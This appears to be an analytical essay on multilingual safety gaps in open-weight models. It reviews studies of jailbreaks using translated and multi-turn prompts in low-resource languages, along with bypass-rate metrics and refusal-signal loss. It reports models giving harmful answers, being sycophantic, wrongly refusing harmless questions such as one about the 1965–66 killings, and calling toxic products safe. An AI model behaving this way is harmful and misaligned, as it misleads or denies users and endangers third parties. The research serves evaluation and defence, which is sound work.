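# Safety in languages an open-weight model barely covers: what developers should test, disclose and share responsibility for

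## How a model can speak a language without having been made safe in it

An open-weight language model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and change. Its developer cannot recall it after release. These models learn from web text in many more languages than their developers deliberately work on. People can therefore converse with a model in a language in which its developer never taught it to decline dangerous requests and never checked its medical advice. A language is *thinly covered* if the model can use it to some degree but the language had little or no part in the model's safety testing or its safety tuning, which is the training that teaches a model to decline harmful requests and answer sensitive ones with care.

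A Tigrinya speaker might ask a model about the medicine a hospital has sent her home with. About 9 million people in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia speak Tigrinya, according to a Rest of World article by Rina Chandran that the blog post *AI companies are at risk of making Silicon Valley's harmful mistakes* quotes. Chandran gave examples of machine translation in the language turning smallpox into syphilis, gonorrhoea into diabetes, and intravenous antibiotics into "intravenous insecticides". *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms* (Orembo, 2026) reports that the UN's scientific panel on AI repeated the insecticide example, and Digital Trends retold it in an article about chatbots without naming the study behind it or the system that made the mistake.

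Nigatu, Mehandru and colleagues (2025), in *Viability of Machine Translation for Healthcare in Low-Resourced Languages*, used Google Translate to translate 500 English sentences into each of two languages, Tigrinya and Amharic. Half the sentences came from World Health Organization documents and half from hospital discharge summaries. Native speakers graded how dangerous each mistake would be for a patient, and a physician who speaks both languages checked the grades. Google Translate consistently translated "antibiotic" as the Tigrinya for insecticide in both datasets, and the team graded a discharge note with that error as life-threatening. Rewording the English first, or translating through a related language, did not reduce the clinical risk where the underlying system was poor.

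That study supports less than its retellings suggest. The team chose sentences to bring out varied errors, so its percentages are a poor guide to error rates in ordinary use. It also tested Google Translate, which nobody consults the way they consult a chatbot. General-purpose models make the same kind of mistakes, though. In *Is MT Ready for the Next Crisis or Pandemic?* (2026), Google's Gemini turned a Dinka phrase about a patient's history of diabetes into a question about a name "given in the sugar". In *Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence vs Professionally Translated Discharge Instructions*, professional translators scored 148 sections of hospital instructions per language without knowing whether AI or a professional had translated them. They found errors with clinical consequences in 92% of the AI-translated Somali sections and 13% of the professionally translated ones. In Spanish,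 the figure was 7% for both.

The closest case to an open-weight chatbot giving advice comes from Hausa, one of the most widely spoken languages in Africa. Inuwa-Dutse (2025) found that GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, presented toxic local products as safe for humans. The study is one of 50 reviewed in *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026).

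### Why each stage of training reaches fewer languages

A developer begins with pre-training, adjusting the model's parameters to make it better at predicting what comes next in an enormous body of text. If Hausa pages are in the collected text and survive the filtering, the model learns some Hausa, even if nobody decided to include it.

A model at this point continues text and does not reliably answer questions. Instruction tuning changes that by training the model on example requests paired with good answers. In preference tuning, the model produces several answers to the same request, a person or another model picks the best one, and further training makes the model more likely to give answers like it. Safety tuning applies these methods to harmful and sensitive requests. The examples show the model declining to help with a weapon, responding carefully to someone in distress, and answering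 normally when a harmless question sounds alarming.

Pre-training uses text that already exists, but most later training uses text that people have to create for each language. People who can create safety-tuning data are especially hard to find, because they must judge whether a request is harmful in their own society and spend working hours on abusive material. Developers can machine-translate English safety data instead, but translation is least dependable for the languages with the least data. Onuoha, Sunu and Sikiru (2026), in *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets*, examined a pipeline that used the same translation and checking steps for Hausa and Swahili. The Swahili material comfortably met the pipeline's own standard for translation quality, but some of the Hausa material fell below it.

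Models often support many languages, but few developers' reports describe safety work in more than one. *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (2025) found system reports for 24 of the top-ranked models on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard. Twenty of those models had wide multilingual support, and five of the reports described safety training and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) in more than one language. The count is from 2025, and some developers may have done such work without reporting it, but a speaker deciding whether to trust a model has only the reports to go on.

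This matters because safety tuning in English carries over only in part. A model represents different languages partly in the same internal terms, which is why one tuned mostly in English will follow a request in Swahili. But Lemofouet and colleagues list poor transfer of safety behaviour as one of the main causes of failure in low-resource languages, along with uneven pre-training and too little preference data from native speakers.

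Poor grasp of a language and missing safety behaviour can produce the same bad answer. A model may misread a dangerous request as innocent, or understand it and answer anyway. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (Koyejo, 2026) separates the two causes statistically by estimating how hard a language is for a model in general and, separately, how much less safe a particular prompt becomes in that language. However, 22 of the 61 closed-model configurations in the study were more vulnerable in English than in low-resource languages.

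### Four things "covered" can mean

A developer or critic who says that a model covers a language may mean any of four things. These can differ widely, as they do for Swahili in Llama 3.1, a family of open-weight models that Meta released in 2024.

| Meaning of "covered" | What it gives a speaker | Swahili in Llama 3.1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Present in pre-training | The model can produce some of the language | Yes, to judge by its output |
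| Present in tuning | Examples in the language shaped how the model answers | Not among the languages Meta reported |
| Tested for safety | Somebody counted the model's unsafe answers in the language | Not in Meta's reported tests |
| Named as supported | The developer says the model is meant for use in the language | No |

Meta named eight supported languages: English, German, French, Italian, Portuguese, Hindi, Spanish and Thai. It said it had pre-trained the models on more languages, but its published accounts of multilingual tuning and safety testing concerned these eight. So a Swahili speaker could get fluent answers from a model whose developer had reported no safety work in Swahili.

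The four facts can also be true or false in other combinations. For example, a developer may name a language as supported because the model does well on school-exam questions in it, without basing that claim on any safety test.

"Tested for safety" needs the most care, because the test may be much smaller or narrower than the claim suggests. Onuoha and colleagues audited 20 datasets used to support such claims, looking at each *language slice*, the part of a dataset that concerns one language. A dataset advertised as having 14 languages and 20,000 examples may contain only a few hundred machine-translated prompts for a low-resource language, all checked by a single person. They found no native-language material on self-harm or sexual content in either Hausa or Swahili. They also describe an international testing exercise with a carefully made Swahili component, to which Kenya's AI safety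 institute contributed. It tested whether models acting with tools would commit fraud or leak sensitive information. The results therefore don't show how a model answers a suicidal teenager, and they don't support a general claim that "Swahili safety has been evaluated."

### Resource levels, and why Swahili has several

Researchers usually describe languages by resource level. A low-resource language has little digital text or labelled data (text that people have annotated for some task). In the best-known scheme, Joshi and colleagues (2020) sorted the world's languages into six classes, from 0 to 5, by how much labelled and unlabelled data each has. Class 0 languages have almost no data of either kind, while class 5 contains English and a few others with plenty of both.

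Several multilingual safety studies, including two that Onuoha and colleagues audited, use a cruder measure, treating a language as low-resource when it makes up less than 0.1% of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. By that rule, Swahili and Hausa are both low-resource. Onuoha and colleagues place Swahili between Hausa and French because developers can find more datasets for it than for Hausa, and Swahili did fall between the two on most of the points they audited. Swahili looks better still in a 2025 comparison of major language models cited by Chamisa (2026) in *Africa has 2,000 languages. AI content moderation covers fewer than 20*. Only 42 African languages appeared in that comparison in any meaningful way, and Swahili was one of four that the models handled with any consistency.

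These measures capture different things, so there is no need to choose one. None of them describes a particular model. A language's resource level describes its data and helps predict where safety will be weak. But whether a given model covers Swahili thinly depends on what its developer did, so two developers working from the same web archive can leave Swahili speakers in very different positions.

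### What goes wrong, and who is hurt

The failure researchers measure most often is **complying with a harmful request**. They usually report the unsafe-response rate, the share of harmful test prompts that the model answers harmfully. Compliance often hurts third parties, who can be anywhere. Anyone who learns that a model is weak in a language can exploit the weakness, whether or not they belong to the community that speaks it. Compliance can also hurt speakers of the language, since a person in crisis who asks about ways to hurt himself is also making a harmful request.

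**Over-refusal**, declining a harmless request, harms only the speaker. Lucas (2026) reports that in Javanese, GPT-5 produces ethnic slurs and anti-Chinese conspiracy theories that it refuses to write in English, yet turns away a student who asks about the mass killings of 1965–66 in Indonesia. These examples are better as an illustration than as evidence about GPT-5, because the source cited for the slurs dates from 2024, before that model existed. They still show why the unsafe-response rate is not enough on its own. A developer could bring it to zero in Javanese by making the model refuse everything, which would leave the student worse off.

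The Tigrinya patient would face **wrong or careless advice**. Her request is legitimate, so training the model to decline harmful requests does not help her. She needs a model that gives correct medical advice or tells her that it can't. She may also struggle to notice an error, particularly if she turned to the model because no doctor or interpreter who speaks her language was available. The advice could harm her and anyone she looks after.

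A model can also miss **harms specific to a culture** because nobody who wrote its training examples or tests knew about them. A list drafted in California will not include a slur used in one region or a poisonous product sold in one country's markets, however well the list is translated. Translation can also change whether a phrase is harmful, as Lemofouet and colleagues note from a study of harms that depend on cultural context. In *Assessing the Case for Africa-Centric AI Safety Evaluations*, Ireri, Abungu and colleagues (2026) extend the concern to severe harms, arguing that tests designed and validated in Western settings can fail to cover the ways such harms would arise in African settings. The victims may be the speaker or, with incitement, the group that the speaker's neighbours have turned against. The same model output can fall under several of these headings. For example, the toxic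 product in Hausa was both bad advice and a local danger that an English test set would be unlikely to include.

### Who stands between the training run and the patient

With an open-weight model, the Tigrinya speaker often deals with someone other than the developer. An *adapter* may have trained the released model further, for instance to improve its Tigrinya. A *deployer*, perhaps a health charity with a phone app, offers the model to *users* like her. One person can fill all these roles by downloading a model to a laptop and talking to it.

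Each handover can change how safe the model is. Lemofouet and colleagues cite experiments by Upadhayay and Behzadan (2025) in which further training on a new language weakened a model's safety behaviour even though the new data was harmless. An adapter trying only to help Tigrinya speakers could therefore give them a model that is more fluent but less safe. The deployer's choices also affect safety, even if the model's parameters stay the same. Orembo distinguishes risks from a model's capabilities from risks that arise where institutions use it, and counts language failures among the latter. For example, a mistranslation that would be a nuisance in a phrasebook app could be fatal on a discharge sheet.

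A company that keeps its model on its own servers retains some control over it after release. Every prompt passes through the company's machines, so it can run a guard model (a separate classifier that screens prompts or answers for harmful content), watch for patterns of misuse, and replace the model for all users at once. Onuoha and colleagues cite a 2026 replication which found that one kind of attack in low-resource languages, highly effective against a 2023-era model, had largely stopped working on newer commercial models.

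The developer of an open-weight model has none of these controls over copies that run elsewhere. It does not see the conversations, so it will not learn that the Tigrinya answers are dangerous unless somebody tells it. It can publish a guard model alongside the main one, but it cannot make a deployer switch it on, and the guard model may itself be weak in Tigrinya. If the developer releases a corrected version, the old one stays on every machine whose owner does not replace it. Open weights do let Tigrinya-speaking engineers test and repair the model themselves without the developer's permission, which they cannot do with a closed model. But they need money and data to do this, and the shortage of Tigrinya data is a large part of why the model was weak in the first place.

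## How much safety is lost outside the well-covered languages

In the best-known measurement, Deng and colleagues (2023) translated harmful English prompts into nine other languages and gave them to ChatGPT and GPT-4. They found that prompts in low-resource languages were about three times as likely to draw harmful content as prompts in high-resource ones. *All Languages Matter* (2023) tested four models, two of them open-weight (LLaMA-2-Chat and Vicuna), and found that all four were much less safe outside English, with the worst results in Bengali, Hindi and Japanese.

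Newer models handle a plainly translated request much better. In *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages*, Marx and Dunaiski (2026) tested seven commercial models in English, Afrikaans, Swahili, isiXhosa and isiZulu. They used 47 of Deng and colleagues' prompts, chosen because they survived machine translation well. Only DeepSeek's model gave harmful answers more than 10% of the time, with 17.4% in isiZulu (about eight answers) and 13.0% in Swahili (about six). Every model did best in English, but the differences between languages were not statistically significant, and a modest gap would be hard to detect with 47 prompts.

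Marx and Dunaiski compare these results with the 83.49% harmful-response rate that Deng and colleagues found for GPT-3.5 in Swahili. That comparison probably overstates the progress. Deng and colleagues tested the translated requests both alone and with added instructions meant to defeat the model's safeguards. ChatGPT averaged about 81% with the added instructions, so the Swahili figure seems to come from that version of the test.

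The same commercial models still often give harmful responses in longer conversations. Marx and Dunaiski machine-translated 55 conversations in which a person works towards a harmful goal over several turns. In Swahili, harmful-response rates ran from 41.8% for Claude 3.5 Haiku to 70.9% for DeepSeek. The English rates were higher, from 52.7% to 83.6%, so the results are evidence that these models are weak in long conversations, but poor evidence that they are weaker in Swahili than in English. The comparison is also biased towards higher rates in English, because the conversations came from attacks that had already worked in English.

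The rates for isiXhosa and isiZulu were lower still, and the models produced more gibberish in both. When native speakers corrected the opening prompt and continued the conversation themselves, the average rate rose from 49.1% to 61.7% in isiZulu and from 45.7% to 58.0% in isiXhosa. Marx and Dunaiski conclude that translation quality decides whether such attacks succeed, but some of the gain must come from people adjusting to what the model had just said, because human testers also raised the English rate, from 72.7% to 88.1%, with no translation to correct.

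### Counting only the prompts a model handles safely in English

A raw unsafe-response rate in Hausa mixes two kinds of failure. Some of the prompts would have drawn a harmful answer in English too, and so tell us nothing about Hausa. Migone (2026), in *Global Security Blind Spots*, removes these by conditioning on English safety. The study covers ten widely deployed models in English and 78 low-resource languages. For a model $m$ and a language $L$, the bypass rate is

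$$B_{m,L} = \frac{\text{number of prompts } m \text{ answers safely in English but unsafely in } L}{\text{number of prompts } m \text{ answers safely in English}}$$

Suppose a model answers 10 of 100 prompts unsafely in English and 30 unsafely in Hausa, with 8 prompts answered unsafely in both. Of the 90 prompts it answers safely in English, 22 get unsafe answers in Hausa, so the bypass rate is 24%. Subtracting the English unsafe rate from the Hausa rate gives 20 percentage points, because the two prompts that were unsafe only in English offset two of those 22.

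Across the ten models, mean bypass rates ranged from 21.9% to 44.4%. These are much higher than the rates Marx and Dunaiski found for single translated requests. The difference may be because the two studies used different models, prompts and languages, or because Marx and Dunaiski kept only the best translations. The range covers all ten models together, so it isn't an estimate for open-weight models alone.

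The bypass rate counts only losses of safety. Models often answer the same prompt differently when asked twice, so if you asked the English questions a second time, some answers that were safe the first time would be unsafe and would count as "bypasses" from English to English. The baseline is therefore somewhat above zero. This matters more in low-resource languages, where Koyejo found that models' answers were less predictable from one run to the next.

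Migone also found that the risk was concentrated in some language families, in a pattern that the ten models broadly shared. The company Welo Data (2025) had announced what appears to be an earlier version of the study, with the same numbers of models and languages and 210,000 model-prompt pairs. Welo Data (2026) singled out the Niger-Congo family, which includes Swahili, Yoruba and isiZulu, and the Nilo-Saharan family, which includes Dinka. It reported that unsafe answers about hate and discrimination rose from below 10% in English to 40–50% in several low-resource languages. The company sells multilingual training data that would help close such gaps, so it has an interest in finding large ones.

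The shared pattern may partly reflect bad translation. If a translation system handles Dinka so poorly that many prompts come out as repeated or meaningless fragments, every model receives the same fragments, and Dinka will tend to rank similarly for all ten, whatever their safety tuning. Migone acknowledges that these breakdowns, which the study calls degenerate translations, track the shared ordering of families too closely for the study to separate the two. But the models also differed in which families they did poorly on. Those differences were statistically significant and remained after every control in the study, and shared bad translations can't easily explain them.

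It is reasonable to conclude that a model's safety in English often fails to carry over to other languages, and that models lose it in different places. It is much less certain which model loses the most, because nine of the ten models changed rank when Migone calculated the bypass rate under three conditioning schemes, all meant to estimate the same quantity from the same answers.

A made-up example shows how the ranking of two models can depend on which prompts are counted. Model A answers 90 of 100 prompts safely in English but answers 27 of those unsafely in Hausa, a bypass rate of 30%. Model B answers only 60 safely in English and 15 of those unsafely in Hausa, a rate of 25%, so B looks better. But B's 60 may be the easier prompts, because it had already failed the harder ones in English. Suppose both models answered the same 55 prompts safely in English, and A fails 8 of these in Hausa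 while B fails 13. On those prompts their rates are 15% and 24%, so A looks better. Both calculations are correct, but the first uses a different set of prompts for each model and the second uses the same set for both. A developer who publishes only one of them can get a flattering rank just from the choice of prompts.

### Models that are less safe in English

Koyejo's study is the strongest evidence against assuming that safety always falls as a language gets rarer. It tested 61 model configurations (each a model at one randomness setting) on 315 prompts in each of ten languages, running each prompt ten times, for about 1.9 million answers. Another model graded the answers, and on a sample of 300, its safe-or-unsafe ratings matched human graders' at least 93% of the time.

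In 22 configurations, English had the highest unsafe-response rate of the ten languages, contrary to the overall trend. These were all 16 Grok configurations, all four DeepSeek ones and two of the five Claude ones. The 22 are about a third of all configurations, but they represent far fewer than 22 separate models because one model can appear at four settings. The effect was large in Grok, whose unsafe-response rate was 22.0% in English and 12.3% in Bengali. DeepSeek's overall rate was around 3%, so its rates could not differ much between languages.

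Failure to understand the questions does not fully explain why Grok looked safe in Bengali. Koyejo classed only 2.2% of Grok's responses as incomprehension, and after correcting for these, Grok was still 6 to 9 percentage points less safe in English than in every low-resource language tested. A second set of prompts gave a similar count, 22 of 53 configurations, but with eight more from GPT and eight fewer from Grok. Whether a model is worse in English therefore seems to depend partly on what it is asked. The study does not explain the mechanism.

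These results all come from models that the study treats as closed, so they provide little direct evidence about open-weight ones. DeepSeek is a partial exception because the company publishes the weights of its main chat models, although the study used them through a paid service.

The study's statistical model comes from exam marking. A student can fail a question because the student is weak, because the question is hard, because the whole exam was in a difficult language, or because this one question became harder in translation. Koyejo treats a safe answer as a pass and estimates the chance of one as

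$$P(\text{safe}) = \sigma\big(\alpha_i\,[(\theta_j + \delta_{jL}) - (\beta_i + \gamma_L + \tau_{iL})]\big)$$

where $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Four of the terms do most of the work:

- $\theta_j$ is the general robustness of model $j$.
- $\beta_i$ is how hard prompt $i$ is to handle safely, judged from English.
- $\gamma_L$ is how much harder language $L$ makes every prompt.
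- $\tau_{iL}$ is the extra difficulty of this particular prompt in this particular language.

Of the other two terms, $\delta_{jL}$ lets a model be safer or less safe in one language than its general robustness would suggest, and $\alpha_i$ lets some prompts separate safe models from unsafe ones more sharply than others. Without constraints, different combinations of values for the terms could fit the data equally well, so the study sets the language terms to zero for English and ties the scale to 40 prompts that work much the same in every language.

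In Javanese, 44% of the remaining prompts were harder than in English even after allowing for the language's general effect, compared with 34% in Swahili and 17% to 27% in the other seven languages. The prompts with the largest extra difficulty were more often about physical matters such as theft and weapons than about abstract ones such as discrimination. This breakdown is more useful than a single rate because a developer could use it to decide what to repair first.

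Koyejo calls $\gamma_L$ the difficulty of processing a language, but the model estimates it only from whether answers were safe. A high value means that safety falls generally in that language, but it doesn't show that poor comprehension is the reason.

### Results for open-weight models

*How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) reports results for eight open-weight models by language. The table gives the percentage of translated harmful prompts that succeeded against six of them.

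| Language | Qwen-27B | gpt-oss | Olmo-32B | Llama-70B | Gemma-31B | Apertus-70B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English | 0.3 | 0.3 | 4.1 | 11.9 | 1.6 | 4.3 |
| Albanian | 0.3 | 0.6 | 17.6 | 5.1 | 2.5 | 19.5 |
| Amharic | 0.9 | 0.9 | 3.9 | 5.0 | 3.7 | 9.0 |
| Bengali | 0.3 | 0.4 | 15.6 | 6.8 | 3.7 | 10.8 |
| Chinese | 0.2 | 0.4 | 7.5 | 12.2 | 6.8 | 15.5 |
| Czech | 0.2 | 0.3 | 11.3 | 1.7 | 3.9 | 16.3 |

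Open-weight models can avoid a large gap between languages, since Qwen-27B and gpt-oss stay below 1% in every row. In Albanian, Olmo-32B is about four times as vulnerable as it is in English, while Llama-70B is less than half as vulnerable. The amount of data in a language does not fully explain these differences, because Olmo does worse in Czech than in Amharic, which has far less text online.

Some of the low rates may be misleading. *How I Aligned Your Model* scores only usable responses, and Apertus-70B falls into repetitive loops on most Amharic prompts, so its 9.0% rate covers only an unrepresentative minority of its Amharic answers. A low rate for gpt-oss also doesn't rule out bad advice, such as the claim, which Inuwa-Dutse found in Hausa, that toxic products were safe.

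Different tests of the same model can also give very different results. *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (2025) tested Llama-3.1-8B with 572 translated harmful prompts in each of 14 languages, and the model complied with 82.9% of those in Yoruba. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) tested the same model with 75 prompts in Yoruba and found at most 8 unsafe answers (under 11%).

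Both studies tested Llama-3.1-8B, but almost everything else differed. The first translated the answers back into English before a classifier graded them. The second graded its answers with a small guard model and used a different collection of prompts. Any of these differences could explain part of the gap, and unless a Yoruba speaker reads the answers, there is no good way to tell which number is closer to the truth. Both studies did find that the model is less safe outside English. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* found no unsafe answers to 75 English prompts, but 35 unsafe answers to 375 prompts in Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog.

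Over-refusal varies by language too. *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation* (2026) compared Llama-3.1-8B with Qwen2.5-7B, another small open-weight model, in 12 languages. Llama refused 97.5% of one set of unsafe prompts in English but only 69.5% in Turkish. Qwen refused unsafe prompts at a largely stable rate across languages, but its over-refusal rate was 6.4% in English and between 13.0% and 23.7% in the other languages. Reporting only the unsafe-response rate would hide this difference.

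A model can also score well on safety tests because it doesn't understand the prompts. *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026) found that the success rate of harmful prompts against the open-weight model Aya 101 was 35 percentage points lower in Yoruba than in English, but warns that such a drop counts as safety only if the model understood the prompts. Against GPT-4o mini, a closed model, the success rate rose from 18% in English to 41% in Yoruba. In Nigerian Pidgin, which shares much of its vocabulary with English, the rate was 15 points higher than in English for each of two open-weight models, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3 32B.

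Safety can be weaker even in languages with plenty of data. *RedVox* (2026) tested eight models with spoken requests in five languages. The unsafe-response rate was 5.1% in English and 10.0% in the other languages, a gap largely due to open models. Voxtral, an open-weight speech model from the French company Mistral, reached 28% in both Spanish and French.

### The same question in twelve Indian languages

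Most tests so far start from prompts written for English speakers. For *IndicSafe*, Pattnayak and Chowdhuri (2026) wrote 500 prompts about South Asian concerns such as caste, religious hatred and false health remedies. Native speakers translated them into 12 languages, from Hindi and Bengali to Odia and Nepali. The researchers collected 60,000 answers from ten models, most of which have downloadable weights, and used GPT-4o to label each as safe, unsafe, a refusal or ambiguous.

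About half the answers (50.5%) were safe, 18.7% were unsafe, 18.4% were refusals and the rest were ambiguous. Some models refused harmless questions in Indian scripts, while others gave unsafe answers far too often. The highest unsafe rates came from two small, fairly old open-weight models, Qwen1.5-7B (49.5%) and Mistral-7B (45.5%). Meta's Llama 4 is also open-weight but gave safe answers 79% of the time, so openness alone can't explain the failures.

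The study's headline figure is cross-language agreement of 12.8%, the share of prompts for which a model's answers received the same label in all 12 languages. The measure is very strict, because one differing label is enough for a prompt to fail. If each version of a prompt had an independent 84% chance of getting that prompt's usual label, all twelve would agree only about 12% of the time, so the low figure does not necessarily mean that the models behave almost at random from one language to the next. A change from a safe answer to a polite refusal also counts as disagreement, even though neither endangers anyone.

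GPT-4o's grading also adds some noise. When human annotators checked 3,000 labels, their agreement with GPT-4o was 0.64, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The 12.8% is therefore good evidence that a safety result in one Indian language can't stand in for the other eleven, but weak evidence of how often the difference is dangerous. English isn't always safer, either. When the researchers asked whether Brahmins are superior to other castes, GPT-4o labelled the English and Hindi versions unsafe and the Odia, Telugu and Punjabi versions safe or ambiguous.

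### Why the gap appears

One explanation is that safety tuning has less effect in languages a model knows less well. *LSR* (2026), a benchmark for West African languages, cites earlier work in which training on human preferences cut harmful output by about 45% in high-resource languages but only 20% in low-resource ones.

Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, looked for this loss inside the models. A language model converts a prompt into long lists of numbers, called hidden states, as it passes through the model's layers. In English, harmful and harmless prompts produce hidden states that differ in a consistent direction, and earlier research links this direction to refusal. The researchers calculated it by taking the average hidden state for harmful English prompts and subtracting the average for harmless ones. They did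 the same for Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili, and measured how much of the English difference reappeared:

$$\text{retained signal} = \frac{r_{\text{English}} \cdot r_{L}}{r_{\text{English}} \cdot r_{\text{English}}} \times 100\%$$

Here $r_L$ is the difference between harmful and harmless prompts in language $L$. 100% means the full English signal is present in that language, zero means none of it is, and a negative result means the difference runs in the opposite direction to English.

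For three open-weight models of 7 to 8 billion parameters (Mistral, Llama and Qwen2.5), the retained signal was under 10% in 11 of the 12 model-language pairs. The exception was Swahili in Llama, at about 27%. With literally translated prompts, the retained signal was negative in six pairs. Rewriting the prompts to sound natural in each culture made little difference to most of these figures, which suggests that clumsy translation was not the main problem.

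The natural reading is that the models detect some of the meaning of a harmful Hausa prompt but do not connect it to the mechanism that makes them refuse. I would be wary of concluding much more than that.

 

The figures describe hidden states at one middle layer, not the model's answers, and a model might refuse in Hausa through a mechanism that doesn't resemble the English one. English is also the only point of comparison, so the figures don't show how much of the signal another well-covered language, such as German or French, would keep. Swahili kept far more of the signal in Llama than the other three languages did, yet in *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* it tied with Bengali for the highest unsafe-response rate of the languages tested on Llama-3.1-8B. The difference from the other languages was only a few answers, but the result doesn't support using the hidden signal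 as a substitute for testing.

Despite its title, *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* claims a shared refusal direction only for languages in which a model is already reasonably safe. It classes Yoruba as misaligned for both Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. Its claim is consistent with these findings if safety tuning creates a mechanism that well-covered languages share but that prompts in some thinly covered languages barely activate.

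*Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* (2026) provides the best evidence that a developer's own choices affect the gap. Shah, Singh and colleagues tested six open-weight models in 38 languages for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user whether or not the user is right. They gave each model two ready-made replies to a prompt, one endorsing the user's premise and one disagreeing or declining, and recorded which reply the model assigned a higher probability to. This avoids having a model generate text in a language it can barely write.

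All six models were more sycophantic in the five languages that barely appear in ordinary tuning data, including Khmer, Lao and Burmese, than in high-resource languages. The increase ranged from 11.1 percentage points for Llama 3.1 8B to 36.4 for Sarvam-M, a model built for Indian languages. The increase was no smaller on safety-critical topics. In Qwen 2.5 7B, it was 19.8 points on those topics and 18.2 on neutral ones.

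A model that could not understand the prompt and guessed would pick the sycophantic reply half the time, so poor comprehension could explain some of the increase. Guessing alone would not explain why several models picked it more than 70% of the time on safety-critical topics, but a bias towards the wording of agreeable replies might.

In the middle group of 14 languages, which includes Hindi, Tamil and Urdu, the penalty almost disappeared in two models whose developers had worked on such languages. Compared with high-resource languages, sycophancy was 0.8 points higher in Gemma 3 12B and 1.0 point lower in Sarvam-M. But Sarvam-M had the largest increase in the five least-covered languages, so work on one group of languages evidently did not protect speakers of another.

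Shah and colleagues also point to the tokenizer, which cuts text into the pieces a model reads. Its vocabulary favours languages with plenty of text, so a word in Khmer may take many more pieces than a word in English. The models tended to be more sycophantic in languages that needed more pieces per word. Tokenization is a plausible cause, but its effect is hard to separate from that of a lack of training, because languages with little text usually suffer from both. Grammar looks less important, at least in terms of word order, the one aspect that Welo Data's *The Hidden Flaw in LLM Safety* (2025) examined. Word order had no meaningful effect on safety, and the company attributes the pattern to how much data each language family has.

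Some of the gap comes from the prompts themselves. Koyejo asked native speakers about 30 perfectly translated prompts that were unusually hard for models in Chinese, Thai or Bengali. In 12, they found a cultural mismatch, such as an American slur or a request that sounded less threatening in their language. Thirty prompts are too few to show how common such mismatches are. Translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in prompt-specific difficulty, but a few serious mistranslations produced some of the most extreme cases.

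### What a developer can foresee without testing

Research on these questions is still limited. *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* reviewed nearly 300 papers published between 2020 and 2024 and found that the gap between English and other languages was growing. Even well-resourced languages other than English received very little attention, and researchers rarely studied any of them on its own. Much of the evidence above appeared after the review's cut-off, but the newer studies often cover the same few languages, such as Swahili, Yoruba and Bengali, and none of the language-by-language figures above concerns Tigrinya.

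A developer can nevertheless foresee the general problem. In *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by leading AI developers, acknowledges emerging evidence that safety training can degrade outside English, particularly in lower-resource languages and in prompts that mix languages. A company releasing a model in late 2026 can't reasonably be surprised if its safety tuning is weaker in some language it never tested.

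Without testing, a developer can't tell which languages are weak, how weak they are, or whether speakers will get harmful answers or needless refusals. A good English score isn't enough to answer these questions, and neither is a count of how much text a language has online. Llama-70B was safer in Czech, Albanian and Amharic than in English, while Llama-3.1-8B was much less safe in Turkish than in English.

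## What developers owe speakers of thinly covered languages, and why

A knife maker can foresee that some of its customers will cut themselves, yet few people think it owes them more than a well-made knife, because customers know that knives cut. A Hausa speaker who asks a chatbot whether a product from the market is safe doesn't know that nobody checked how the chatbot answers such questions in Hausa. The case for saying that the developer owes her something has five premises:

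1. The developer can foresee that the model will do harm in some of the languages it has not covered.
2. Only the developer knows which languages it tuned and tested for safety.
3. Users cannot see the gap for themselves.
4. The developer cannot take the model back after releasing the weights.
5. The developer gains from wide use of the model, or from claims about how many languages it handles.

Under an ordinary moral principle, someone who exposes other people to a danger that he can foresee and they can't see should warn them and take reasonable steps to reduce it. Product law in many countries applies a version of this principle to manufacturers, who have a duty to warn of foreseeable dangers that a buyer would not readily notice. The first three premises are enough to give the developer a duty to warn, and the last two help settle how much more it owes.

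Other people also contribute to the harm. Someone may have retrained the model, and a charity may have put it in an app. In a 1996 essay on computing, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum called this the problem of many hands. When many people contribute to a system, the person closest to the harm is often not the one who made the decision behind it. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which Nissenbaum co-wrote, extends the problem to pre-trained models that other people reuse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* describes a similar difficulty in linking the person who acts to the person affected.

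Nissenbaum adopts the philosopher Joel Feinberg's account of blame, in which a person is to blame for a harm if he helped to cause it and his part in it was faulty. Having many contributors makes the faulty ones harder to find, but it doesn't excuse any of them. So it makes sense to ask what a careful developer would have done, given its knowledge and resources.

### Hard cases for the premises

Developers seem least able to foresee mistakes in a language their model learned by accident. Even a team that set out to build an English model can end up with one that has learned other languages, because web datasets labelled as monolingual often contain them (Peppin, Kreutzer and colleagues, 2025, *The Multilingual Divide and Its Impact on Global AI Safety*). Although such a team could not have foreseen a particular mistake in Hausa about a particular product, it could have foreseen that the model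 would pick up some languages nobody had checked. That is enough to require a general warning about untested languages, but not a test in Hausa.

Once a developer has seen people rely on one of its models in languages it didn't claim to support, it also can't call this an accident with the next model. Peppin and colleagues give the example of Mistral, which claimed only a handful of languages for its models although multilingual users relied on them heavily. Cooper and colleagues describe a similar change in software, where programmers could call certain bugs inevitable until better debugging tools made the same errors look negligent. Safety failures in Hausa may now look negligent too, because developers have a way to test for them. *AfriGuard* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) provides about 1,000 safety test prompts in each of ten African languages, including Hausa, and native speakers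 checked the translations. A developer releasing a model in 2023 had few tests like this.

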